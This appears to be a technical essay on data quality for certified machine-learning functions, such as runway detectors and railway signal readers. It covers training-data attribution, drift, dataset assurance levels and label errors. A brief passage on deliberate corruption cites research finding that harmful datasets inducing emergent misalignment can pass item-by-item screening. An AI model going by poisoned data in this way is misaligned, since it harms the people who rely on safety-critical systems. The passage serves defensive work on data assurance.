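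To see how the approximation works, suppose a model has a single internal number and learns the average of five measurements, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, by minimising half the squared error. Its number is then 12. To estimate the effect of removing the 20, the method divides the gradient for that measurement, 12 − 20 = −8, by 5 and adds the result to 12. This predicts 10.4, while retraining gives exactly 10. With thousands of measurements, the difference would be negligible.

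The formula suits neural networks less well. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that it assumes training has reached a true minimum, where the error rises in every direction. Developers usually stop training before that, and in some directions the error is flat or falls. The usual fixes make the formula solvable but change what it estimates. The Hessian of a large network is also too big to invert, so every practical method approximates it.

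### How reliable the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such methods on small language models. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern. If only the first model handled the pattern correctly, it had presumably learned the pattern from the removed sentences, so a good method should score those sentences highly.

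The share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the pattern varied widely. It reached at most 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars" and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", for which an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related, such as ones like "The boy hurt his knee", so they may have helped the model indirectly.

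The methods did worse on facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. At most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. The retraining result matters more for accident investigation. The model trained on Wikipedia correctly answered about 660 of the facts that its text supported. The researchers then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model failed on only 261 of the facts the first model had answered correctly. The filter may have missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes infer a fact from related ones. Still, for most of these facts, there was no identifiable group of sentences whose removal would have changed the answer.

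Randomness in training causes a further problem. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied the standard check on these methods, in which researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and compare its outputs with the predicted ones. Two models trained on the same subset also differ, because their random starting values and the order of their data differ. For a small image classifier, this randomness caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. For two text tasks, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39.

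At a ratio of 3.43, even a perfect method would correlate at only 1/√(1 + 3.43) ≈ 0.48 with the results of single retraining runs. Averaging five runs per subset would raise this to 0.77. The effect of one image is presumably much smaller than that of a whole subset. If a developer deletes a suspicious image, retrains once and the failure disappears, the image may not have caused the failure. The developer should train several models with the image and several without before drawing a conclusion.

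Newer methods follow the training run step by step instead of examining only the finished model. *MAGIC* (2025) reports almost perfect correlations between the predicted and actual effects of removing a random 1 per cent of the data, where older methods often scored below 0.4, though its accuracy fell when 20 per cent was removed. Sindlinger and colleagues say such methods are hard to apply to many failures at once. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) adds that their users can't tell how large the error is in their own training run.

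An investigator may not need exact scores. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses a popular fast method and concludes that the method's full ranking can differ significantly from the true one, but that it reliably finds the most influential items. This suggests that developers could reasonably use the method in safety work to shortlist perhaps 200 images, whose labels people then check. If 30 of the labels are wrong, the developer has found a real fault in the data, even if the scores are inaccurate. Finding no faults in the shortlist would not show that the other 99,800 images are labelled correctly.

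### Pretrained models

Developers often start from a *pretrained model*, which someone else has trained on a large general collection, and continue training it on their own images. Even if they document their own images perfectly, the model's behaviour still depends partly on the original collection.

That collection may be unavailable. Sindlinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 models for comparison, whose training data they describe as text from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI released the models but not the text. Collecting the same pages again would not recover it, because many have changed or disappeared.

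Public datasets often have poor records. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent of licences were missing, and more than half of the stated ones were wrong. The audit didn't cover safety-related images, but a licence is one of the easiest facts to record, so the history of individual items is unlikely to be better recorded.

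If data comes from an open source or a contractor, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage in the pipeline, such as the download, as the origin. The applicant must also clarify how the data was managed between the true origin and the new one. Similarly, an aviation database supplier can rely on a state's official publication without repeating the survey, but there the state accepts responsibility for the values. Nobody accepts that responsibility for a collection of web images, and an applicant can't explain how an undisclosed collection was managed.

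A developer can still record the pretrained model's version and checksum, and test the final model thoroughly. Nobody can compare the test images with a secret training set, so the simplest precaution is to use images recorded after the pretrained model's release, which can't have been in its training data. The developer could also train a second model entirely on documented images. If that model performs about as well, there is little reason to accept the unknown data.

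### Resolution and format

A developer can specify the resolution of an image in pixels, much as a surveyor specifies the last digit of a coordinate. The requirement should apply to the image the model receives, because the camera's image may be much sharper. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. A runway 45 m wide and 5 km away spans about 15 pixels. If the developer shrinks the images to 640 pixels wide to speed up training, it spans only about 5. EASA asks for requirements on this processing in both development and operation, so that the aircraft prepares its images the same way the developer did.

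Equipment can affect a model even when the number of pixels stays the same. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to find tumours in microscope images from three hospitals. It was right on 93.2 per cent of other images from those hospitals but on only 70.3 per cent of images from a hospital it had not seen, although all the images would have met the same requirement for size and file type. The hospitals differed in their patients and in how they stained and scanned the tissue, so the scanner accounts for an unknown part of the drop.

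Format still needs a precise definition, because software can misread a valid file without raising an error. Datasets commonly store a box around an object as four numbers. The numbers "100, 100, 40, 40" could describe a box 40 pixels wide and high, centred on the point (100, 100), or one whose top left corner is at that point. A program that assumes the wrong convention would misplace every box in the dataset. In this example, the correct and misplaced boxes would share only a seventh of their combined area. MLCommons lets developers declare what the numbers mean.

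## When does training or test data go out of date?

A navigation database expires on a date known in advance. The edition that took effect on 26 November 2026 is valid for 28 days, until the next one replaces it on 24 December. Most of its coordinates will still be right after that, but nobody vouches for them any longer. The FAA therefore wants the flight manual to state any restrictions on flying with an expired database.

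A trained model has no fixed expiry date. A runway detector trained on images from 2022 to 2024 will still reflect those years in 2030 unless someone retrains it and tests the new version.

EASA's 2024 concept paper lists timeliness only in the means of compliance for DA-04. It defines timeliness much as aviation always has but gives no method for checking it. A developer who writes a timeliness requirement still has to find a way to check it, because EASA expects developers to verify data against the data quality requirements (DQRs) at each step of data management.

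EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07, its proposal for detailed specifications, doesn't mention timeliness. But in its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage "data drift" after deployment.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies EASA's timeliness requirement to radar data for a simulation of British airspace. The researchers ask whether the data come from a period that suits the model's use. They expect further development to need prompt operational data instead of stored recordings.

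The term "timeliness" can cause confusion because its meaning in aviation is closer to what Japan AISI's *Data quality management guidebook* (2025) and ISO/IEC 5259-2 call "currentness". Both documents list the two attributes separately. Broadly, currentness concerns the age of the data, and timeliness concerns the delay before it becomes available.

### Three kinds of change

The right response to drift depends on what has changed. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three kinds.

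In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. This can happen when an airline fits new cameras, or when an airport replaces its filament runway lights with LEDs. The old labels are still correct, but the developer needs new images.

In *label shift*, some situations become more or less common. Suppose a car's detector misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians and 3 per cent of cyclists. If a city builds cycle lanes and the share of cyclists among the people the car meets rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the overall miss rate rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 per cent. The developer can calculate this from the old test results by giving cyclists more weight, as long as the cyclists look much as they did before.

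In *concept drift*, the correct label for the same input changes. In 2016, an international panel of pathologists removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of a type of thyroid tumour that almost never spreads. A slide labelled "cancer" in 2015 may now need a different label. The developer can keep the old slides but needs pathologists to relabel them. Some cases will need more slides from the edge of the tumour, to rule out invasion.

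Some researchers use these terms differently. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in inputs or labels that affects a model's predictions. A DQR should therefore describe the change it refers to.

### How quickly models have aged

To measure ageing, researchers train a model on data up to a certain date and test it on later data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) did this for six tasks and, for comparison, also tested each model on held-out data from the training period. The table shows four of the tasks.

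| Task | Training data | Later test data | Score, same period | Score, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the sex of a person in a school yearbook portrait | Before 1970 | From 1970 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Identify land use in a satellite image | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Predict readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Predict death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |

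The first three scores are percentages of correct answers. The last is the chance that the model rates a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 50. That score had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs on the later data, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

These results show how much a model's performance can decline over time, but not how common such declines are, because Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which later performance was substantially worse. They also tried 13 training methods, including several designed to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

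Data doesn't always go out of date steadily. The yearbook models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some fashions had come back.

Holzinger and Colletti repeated the yearbook test with 21 networks and a series of cut-off dates. The most accurate were convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns to classify an image. They classified about 93 per cent of portraits correctly from the period covered by their training data, but only 79 per cent of later ones. Accuracy fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for pretrained networks, in which only a final layer was trained on the portraits. However, most of the photographs used for pretraining probably date from long after the cut-off dates, so they may already have included the later fashions.

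Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at release is often the least robust later, but it can still be the right choice. In the yearbook test, the network whose accuracy fell least lost only 7 points, but it was right on just 62 per cent of later portraits, well below the convolutional networks.

The rate of ageing also depends on the task, so no single shelf life would suit every dataset. Most of the networks lost only about 3 points when the task was to sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven broad subjects.

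*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models also do worse as the time gap between training and test data grows. Performance fell more when models were trained on older text and tested on newer text than when the order was reversed. Testing today's model on old recordings is therefore likely to underestimate how quickly its performance will decline on new data.

A model's score can fall because its training data is out of date or because the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* points out that accuracy figures from different dates can't separate these two causes. To investigate, a developer can train a second model on recent data and test both models on the same recent images. Suppose a runway detector's miss rate has risen from 1 to 3 per cent. If the second model misses only 1 per cent, the old training data is probably the cause. If it also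 misses 3 per cent, the cause may be something else, such as worn runway markings.

### Why developers still need old data

A developer who deleted all data more than two years old would lose most of the rare events. If an obstacle blocks the runway on one approach in 10,000 and the developer records 20,000 approaches a year, two years of data contain about four obstacles and ten years contain about 20. An old photograph of a van on a runway is still useful even if the airport has since replaced the runway lights.

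The evidence on whether to favour recent data in training is mixed. Yao and colleagues compared training on all past data at once with updating the model one period at a time, which gives the latest period more influence. Updating did better at sorting scientific papers (50.3 per cent correct against 45.9), but worse at classifying satellite images (44.3 per cent against 54.1) and predicting deaths in hospital (a score of 63.4 against 72.9).

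The developer can check whether old images of rare events are still a fair test by comparing the model's error rates on old and new images of common conditions. If the model misses 1 per cent of clear runways in images from both 2018 and 2026, its results on 2018 images of obstacles are probably still informative. If it misses 4 per cent in the 2018 images but only 1 per cent in the 2026 images, the older images differ in some way, such as the camera used, and the old obstacle results are less reliable.

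### The test set ages too

An outdated test set can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a railway introduces LED signals in 2025. On a test set from 2023, the existing signal-reading model misreads 1 per cent of the images and a retrained model misreads 1.5 per cent. On images from 2026, the existing model misreads 3 per cent and the retrained one 1 per cent. A developer who had only the 2023 test set would keep the existing model.

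The 2023 images are still worth keeping while some lines have the old lamps, to check whether retraining has made the model worse at reading those lamps. But the developer can no longer estimate the failure rate in service from these images alone. It helps to decide in advance who will withdraw a test set and on what grounds. The specification described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* includes decommissioning as a phase of the data's life cycle, alongside planning and acquisition.

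Replacing the test set every 28 days would be expensive. By the cautious formula, estimating a failure rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,400 independent images, so thirteen test sets a year would need about 239,000.

### Basing expiry on drift

Developers could instead let a model's approval last until there is evidence that conditions have changed. Such a rule might have four parts:

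- **Known changes:** A new camera, a new type of signal or a revised diagnostic definition triggers a review before the change takes effect.
- **Input monitoring:** Each month, the developer compares the images from service with the test set, using the statistical tests for representativeness. This needs no labels, but it can't detect a change in what the correct label is.
- **Labelled samples:** Each month, people label a random sample of inputs from service, and the developer counts the model's failures.
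- **A latest date:** The approval ends on a fixed date even if nothing has raised an alarm, because the monitoring may have missed something.

The size of the labelled sample determines how quickly the developer notices a problem. Suppose a signal reader misreads 0.5 per cent of signals when it enters service. If the railway labels images of 1,000 separate signals each month, it should find about five failures. If it reviews the system whenever it finds 11 or more failures in a month, it would have a false alarm about once in six years. If the true failure rate doubled to 1 per cent, the count would reach 11 in about 42 per cent of months, so the railway would notice after 2.4 months on average. The safety assessment has to allow for trains running with the higher failure rate until then.

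With 4,000 images a month and a limit of 31 failures, false alarms would be about as rare, but the railway would have a 94 per cent chance of noticing the change in the first month.

To choose the latest date, the developer can repeat the ageing experiments on its own recordings. For example, it could train a model on data from 2020 to 2022 and test it separately on data from 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the failure rate exceeds the permitted level only in the third year, two years would be a reasonable limit. This assumes that conditions keep changing at about the same rate, so known changes need their own rule.

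### Updating a model that has expired

EASA does not accept models that learn in service, so the model in the aircraft is the one the developer tested. However, this also means the model can't adjust itself in flight when a drift alarm goes off. If approval of a retrained version takes a year, airlines must either fly with the outdated model or do without it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes to a device in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. For a model that looks for tumours in scans, it might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fresh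 test set. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission. A change outside the plan, such as using the model for another disease, would normally need a new submission.

This is similar to the FAA's acceptance of database suppliers, though a retrained model needs much more testing than a new database edition.

The FDA's guidance also allows plans for updates that software makes automatically, which would conflict with EASA's position if the model learned in service. Under that position, EASA could still agree in advance to a plan for retraining on the ground, in which a drift alarm would trigger retraining and the model would have to pass a recent test set before release.

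## Can a dataset be given an assurance level?

Suppose a railway buys labelled images to retrain its signal reader, and the contractor describes the data as "high integrity". This could mean that nobody has altered the files since they were labelled, or that the labels are correct. For a certified database, controlled processing supports the first claim and a good survey supports the second. The safety assessment determines the assurance level, which mainly governs the processing.

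ICAO and EASA use "integrity" only for the first claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of engineers, researchers and regulators, uses it for both. Its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) defines integrity as data that is "correct, true and unaltered". A contractor who promises integrity in this sense promises much more, so the railway's data quality requirements (DQRs) should state the two claims separately. One could require every file to match its recorded checksum, and another could limit the label error rate to 1 in 1,000.

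### Protecting a dataset from corruption

The usual defences against corruption carry over to machine learning with little change. The FAA requires a database supplier to define how it confirms that incoming data is uncorrupted, how it protects stored data, and how customers can check what they receive. For images, a developer could meet all three requirements with a *manifest*, which lists every file in the dataset with its checksum and label.

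The developer recomputes the checksums when the images arrive and again before each training run. Checksums for individual files can't detect a missing file, so the developer also uses a manifest, which can detect both missing files and images paired with another image's label. To protect the manifest, the developer restricts who can change it and keeps a checksum for it too.

Processing makes this harder, because shrinking an image changes its pixels, so the old checksum no longer matches. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2020) gives a similar example of software that transforms messages and loses their checksum protection. The developer can record a new checksum after each step, and check the step by repeating it on a few hundred images with a separately written program.

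Checksums can also fail when errors are very frequent. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) describes a data bus, shared by several safety-critical systems, on which a faulty transmitter sent random noise. The receivers' checks were designed for occasional errors, and with so much noise the receivers accepted several false messages a second as valid. This is a minor concern for stored images, where changes are rare. According to the club, engineers can largely discount undetected corruption if a strong checksum is retained through processing and checked afterwards.

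### Labelling creates data

A clerk who types a runway coordinate into a database copies an existing value, so a second clerk can compare the copy with the original. An annotator who records "signal is red" creates the value, as a surveyor does when taking a measurement, so there is no original to compare it with. A checksum can detect later changes to the label, but not whether the label was wrong when it was recorded.

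DO-200B offers limited help here because it mostly covers what happens to data after origination. Its closest equivalent to in-house labelling is probably *tailored data*, which an airline originates for its own exclusive use. The FAA makes the airline solely accountable for this data, including its verification and validation, and forbids suppliers from passing it to anyone else. A developer who labels images for one signal reader is in much the same position. Another company that wants to reuse the labels should first validate them for its own function.

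An assurance level for a labelled dataset therefore has to grade the labelling as well as the storage and processing.

### The levels in the *Data Safety Guidance*

The Safety-Critical Systems Club has worked on grading data for more than a decade, and its guidance covers every industry. The first draft, *Data Safety* (2014), proposed "data integrity levels" modelled on the safety integrity levels used for systems and software. The club later renamed them *data safety assurance levels*. The 2020 edition of the guidance explains that a level indicates how rigorous the argument for the data has to be, not a probability or an amount of integrity.

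That edition sets the level from the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. The descriptions of harm below come from the 2025 edition.

| Severity | Harm to people | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury to one or two people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | Minor injuries to several, or one serious injury | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | Minor injuries to many, or a few serious injuries | 3 | 2 | 1 |
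| Major | Several serious injuries, or one death | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Level 4 is the strictest, but in DO-200B Level 1 is the strictest, so a contract that asks for "Level 1 data" should name the scheme.

Likelihood depends on how directly an error leads to an accident, how much the system relies on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect or correct the error. Engineers rate each of these five factors that applies and use the lowest rating. If a misread red signal could cause a fatal collision and nothing else checks the signal reader, the reader's data belongs at level 4. If many other people and systems check the signal, the likelihood is low and the data belongs at level 3.

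The club admits that using the lowest rating may seem counterintuitive, and it insists that any safeguard an engineer counts must actually be in place. Engineers should be especially careful about claiming that a later test will detect errors in training labels, because a test set labelled by the same annotators may contain the same mistakes.

For each level, the 2025 edition recommends techniques from long tables. These are the ones most relevant to labelled data:

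| Technique | Recommended from | Highly recommended from |
|---|---|---|
| Review or inspection | – | Level 1 |
| Comparison with measurements in the real world | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Audit of the data process | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Planting errors in test data | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Checksums | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Statistical sampling | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Check by a separate person or system | Level 3 | Level 4 |

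The tables list useful techniques, but the club didn't design them for labelling. None of their five data categories, which include data for verifying a system and data that flows through it in service, covers training data. The tables also don't include how many items to sample or how many errors each technique removes. Separate checks don't appear until level 3, although they are especially valuable for labels because reviewers who can see a proposed label tend to accept it.

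In its appendix on machine learning, the club calls for change control of datasets and says that developers have few standards to comply with. For assuring datasets, it refers readers to a University of York method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Developers who use the method build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for the machine-learning component. This suits labelling better than a checklist does, because the developer has to explain why a given amount of checking is enough.

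EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also has a separate chapter that adjusts its objectives to the risk of the application, with a different scale for information security. But the paper's note on stricter DQRs for more critical components doesn't specify which requirements should become stricter or by how much. EASA has based its AI rulemaking on this paper, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, so the binding rules may well leave developers to decide this too.

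Outside safety engineering, British government statisticians assign assurance levels to whole datasets. The *Universal Credit statistics quality assurance of administrative data report* uses a scale from A0 (no assurance) to A3 (comprehensive assurance).

### What a graded labelling process could require

A developer could combine the club's techniques with the methods for measuring label errors. The scheme below uses ICAO's class names and assumes 100,000 images, 67 seconds per label (the time the ImageNet experts took) and 12 combinations of signal colour and lighting.

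| | Routine | Essential | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Read the annotation rules and practise on examples | Pass a test on images with known labels | Pass the test again every month, with people who know the railway's signals |
| Labelling | One person per image | A second person labels 10% of images independently | Two people label every image independently |
| Review | Annotators can refer doubtful images to a supervisor | A third person settles disagreements | A signalling expert settles disagreements and records the reason |
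| Error sampling | Show an error rate below 1% | Show a rate below 0.1% | Show a rate below 0.1% for each of the 12 combinations, and measure the checkers with planted errors |
| Audit | The project team audits itself once | Another department audits every year | An outside organisation audits every year |
| Working time, without training and audits | About 1,900 hours | About 2,100 hours | About 4,500 hours |

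Double labelling accounts for most of the extra time at the critical level. The error sampling takes about 670 hours if the checkers find no errors.

The annotators' test should use images like those they will label. If it contains only clear daylight images, someone who can't read signals in fog can still pass. Seniority is a poor substitute for a test, because even experienced people may label inconsistently, as the study of outdoor camera images found.

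The two annotators must not see each other's labels, and at the critical level they should preferably come from different teams. Otherwise, a misunderstanding from one team's training could affect both labels. The developer should also allow labels to be recorded as disputed. If a signalling expert must choose "red" or "green" for an unreadable signal, the dataset may look more certain than the evidence allows.

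Sampling measures the errors in one delivery of images, and an audit of the process gives some reason to expect similar quality in the next. A dataset from a critical-level process can still fail the 0.1 per cent limit, and the developer then has to correct it whatever the audit found.

### Does more rigour reduce errors?

In theory, double labelling is very effective. Suppose each annotator mislabels 2 per cent of images at random, and there are only two possible labels. One annotator would leave about 2,000 errors in 100,000 images. With two annotators and a third to settle disagreements, an error survives only if at least two of the three would make it:

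3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

That leaves about 118 errors. Adding the second labels takes 1,861 hours and settling the disagreements takes another 73, so the railway needs about one hour of work for each error removed.

If half of each annotator's mistakes are shared by everyone, because the annotation rules are misleading about one type of signal, adding annotators will not remove those 1,000 errors. Only about 30 of the other errors remain, so the error rate falls from 2 per cent to about 1.03 per cent for almost the same cost. Rewriting the misleading rule and relabelling that type of signal would help far more than adding a fourth annotator.

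There is little evidence from real datasets, and some of it looks more like the second case. When Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on each object in KITTI, the resulting class labels were wrong for 3.5 per cent of objects, compared with 3.4 per cent for the original labels. The margin of error was more than 2 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement, but not a reduction like the one from 2,000 errors to 118.

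For aircraft functions, engineers can sometimes replace one function of high integrity with two independent ones of lower integrity. The Safety-Critical Systems Club rejects this substitution for data levels because a second source of data already lowers the level by reducing the system's dependence on the first. Labels also call for caution, since two cheap labels are better than one only to the extent that their errors are independent.

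A developer can test whether the extra work reduces errors. It could send 3,000 images with known labels through both the single and the double process, mixed in with ordinary work so that annotators don't take special care. If the error rates are 2 and 1 per cent, it should find about 60 errors in one and 30 in the other, a difference too large to put down to chance. With 300 images, the expected counts would be six and three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

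### Labels from AI models

An AI model can label a million images for a small fraction of what human labeling costs. In certified data processing, a program that takes over people's work counts as a tool. Broadly, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The standard for tool qualification is RTCA's DO-330, which DO-200B adopts with some changes. Of DO-330's five levels, the least demanding calls mainly for evidence that the tool meets its user's requirements, while the more demanding ones also call for evidence about how its maker developed it.

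A developer who uses a model to label images can either qualify the model or have people check every label. Checking every label removes most of the saving from using the model, and the checkers must label the images without seeing the model's labels.

The other option is to qualify the labelling model, which for the signal reader might involve these steps:

1. The developer states what the tool must do, such as mislabel at most 1 in 1,000 signals of each colour on specified lines, by day and by night.
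2. People label a test set to the critical standard, using images that the labelling model has never seen. With three colours, this takes about 9,000 images if the model makes no errors.
3. The developer runs the model on this test set and fixes the version, settings and written instructions that passed.
4. After any change to these, the developer repeats the test.

Labelling 9,000 images twice takes about 335 hours, while labelling a million images once takes 18,600 hours. Qualification can therefore save a lot of labelling work, even though it requires careful human labels.

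The fourth step follows existing practice, because the FAA requires suppliers to report changes to the tools in their data process. This step may be difficult when another company hosts and updates the model. The more demanding levels of DO-330 are even harder to meet, since the developer may know little about how that company trained the model. The method also relies on a statistical sample, whereas DO-330 normally calls for tests against detailed requirements, which nobody can write for recognising a signal.

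Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench and found probable faults in more than a quarter of the labels based on GPT-4's work, which shows what can happen without a check of this kind. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The audit suggests that a newer model can be good at finding an older one's mistakes, since physicians mostly agreed with the newer one. It doesn't allow a fair comparison with human annotators, because physicians did not label the whole test set from scratch.

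How errors are distributed may matter as much as how many there are. Human annotators get tired and make scattered mistakes, whereas a labelling model may misread one type of signal in every image. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* found that people and models can misread the same images, so a human reviewer won't necessarily catch the mistake.

It therefore seems reasonable to accept labels from a qualified model for training but to get test labels from another source, such as people or the signalling log, so that the test can reveal mistakes copied from the labelling model.

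### Mixing data of different levels

A developer who follows this advice will have data at different assurance levels. For navigation databases, the FAA's rule is to treat mixed data at the higher level or partition it. Partitioning works there because the flight management system looks up one record at a time, so an error in the record of a distant mast doesn't change the recorded position of a runway threshold.

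Training removes this separation. Suppose a developer has 100,000 images with a label error rate of 0.1 per cent and adds 900,000 cheaper images with a rate of 3 per cent. The combined set has 100 + 27,000 = 27,100 errors, a rate of 2.7 per cent. Even if the two groups stay in separate folders under separate access controls, training on both adjusts the same model weights, so nobody can identify a part of the model that depends only on the better images.

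The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that combining data may reduce its integrity to the "lowest common denominator". A trained model can perform better than its worst data would suggest, because scattered label errors partly cancel out and a large, varied dataset may improve the model overall. But the developer can't claim the higher level for the training data based on the better 100,000 images. Training on the cheaper images first and the better ones last doesn't restore the partition between them, since the final model still depends on both.

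The club says partitioning also avoids revalidating a whole dataset when one part changes. This benefit is lost too, because correcting the cheaper images means retraining, which can alter the model's behaviour on any signal.

Bringing all the data up to the higher level would mean labelling the 900,000 cheaper images once more, which would take 16,750 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. Leaving them out would avoid that work but may produce a worse model, particularly if they contain most of the snow and fog.

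A developer can also put the partition between models. One model learns from all the data, and a second learns only from the 100,000 better images. If the two disagree about a signal, the train treats it as red. The second model's parameters then depend only on high-level data, and the program that compares the answers can be conventional software with its own assurance level. But the smaller dataset may leave the second model unreliable in unusual conditions, so the train would stop more often than necessary.

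Partitioning still works for test data, because the developer can score each group of images separately. The developer should do this, since a large group of poorly labelled images could hide a fault that the well-labelled ones would expose. Suppose 3 per cent of 90,000 test images have wrong labels. A model that classified all of them correctly would still appear to make 2,700 errors. If it misread 50 of another 10,000 well-labelled images, the total would rise only to 2,750.

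A high assurance level for the test set alone is not enough for many safety functions, because they need failure rates too low for a test of practical size to demonstrate. A good test will expose the effects of poor training data when they are common failures, but for failures too rare to appear in the test, the developer has to rely on other evidence. That evidence includes how carefully people prepared the training data, although no accepted method converts that care into a failure rate.

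### Deliberate corruption

An ordinary checksum protects against accidental changes to a file but not deliberate ones, because someone who alters the file can compute a new checksum. A developer concerned about tampering needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

The FAA already treats intentional corruption as part of data quality. Suppliers must show that data comes from known sources, prevent unauthorised access to data and tools, and keep records of these precautions. The controls must be stricter at higher assurance levels, and suppliers that mix levels must consider whether the less protected data could expose the more critical data to corruption. This is a serious concern for training data, because images from an open website can influence the model as much as images from a secure archive.

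A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the person who created the label was honest. Reviewing each image and label may not be enough either. "Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research" (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that harmful datasets can pass item-by-item screening. Developers therefore also need to control who contributes data, keep records that let them remove a contributor's items, and test the trained model's behaviour. The 2026 edition of the *Data Safety Guidance* requires anyone claiming conformance to identify and analyse unintended behaviour caused by malicious data.

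## How good must the data be for a given function?

An assurance level governs how carefully people prepare and check data, but a data quality requirement (DQR) also needs a value. For an airport map, an engineer can calculate the allowed map error from the limit on the aircraft's position error and the accuracy of its receiver. If the limit is 5 m, replacing a receiver accurate to 3 m with one accurate to 1 m raises the allowed map error from √(5² − 3²) = 4 m to √(5² − 1²) ≈ 4.9 m.

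No such formula links a signal reader's failure rate to the share of wrong labels in its training set. The developer has to find the tolerable share by experiment:

1. Start with, say, 50,000 images whose labels people have checked to a high standard.
2. Make copies in which 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, imitating the mistakes annotators make.
3. Train several models on each copy, to average out the randomness of training.
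4. Test all the models on the same carefully labelled test set.

Suppose the function allows a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. The models fail on 0.3 per cent of the test images when trained on the original labels, 0.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, and 0.7 per cent when 10 per cent are wrong. The developer could then write a limit of 5 per cent wrong labels into the DQR, but would have to repeat the experiment after changing the network or the size of the training set.

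### Studies that damage the data on purpose

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled images to well-known training sets and tested the trained networks against correct labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Since one random label in ten is correct by chance, only about 11 of every 101 training labels were correct.

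Networks trained on clean MNIST labels usually classify more than 99 per cent of images correctly, so the random labels raised the error rate at least ninefold. The network also needed more correct labels as the share of random ones grew. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Given the same number of images, clean labels always gave better results.

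In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) tested 15 algorithms on tables of data, such as records of borrowers and telephone customers, after degrading six aspects of quality in the training set, the test set or both. For most of the classifiers, changing up to 20 per cent of the training labels lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by no more than 10 per cent. They describe this as no significant loss, but it would be disastrous for a signal reader, whose accuracy might fall from 99.5 per cent to about 90 per cent.

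Missing values harmed classifiers most when the training records were complete but the records they later had to classify were not. Classifiers trained on incomplete records were less affected. A developer who expects a sensor to drop out in service should therefore include such gaps in the training data, even though this lowers the data's measured completeness.

Budach and colleagues found that duplicates had little effect, but they split the data before duplicating any records, so no duplicated record could appear in both the training and test sets. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to relax the rules on independence.

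### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 similar images of yellow signals, and 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 700 images carry the label "yellow", 150 "red" and 150 "green". Yellow is still the most common label, so the model learns to predict it, though its confidence may be only about 70 per cent.

Now suppose the label error rate is still 30 per cent, but all 300 errors mislabel yellow as "green" in images with a low sun. A model that can recognise a low sun then has 300 examples with the same wrong label, so it learns to classify yellow as green in those conditions, possibly with high confidence.

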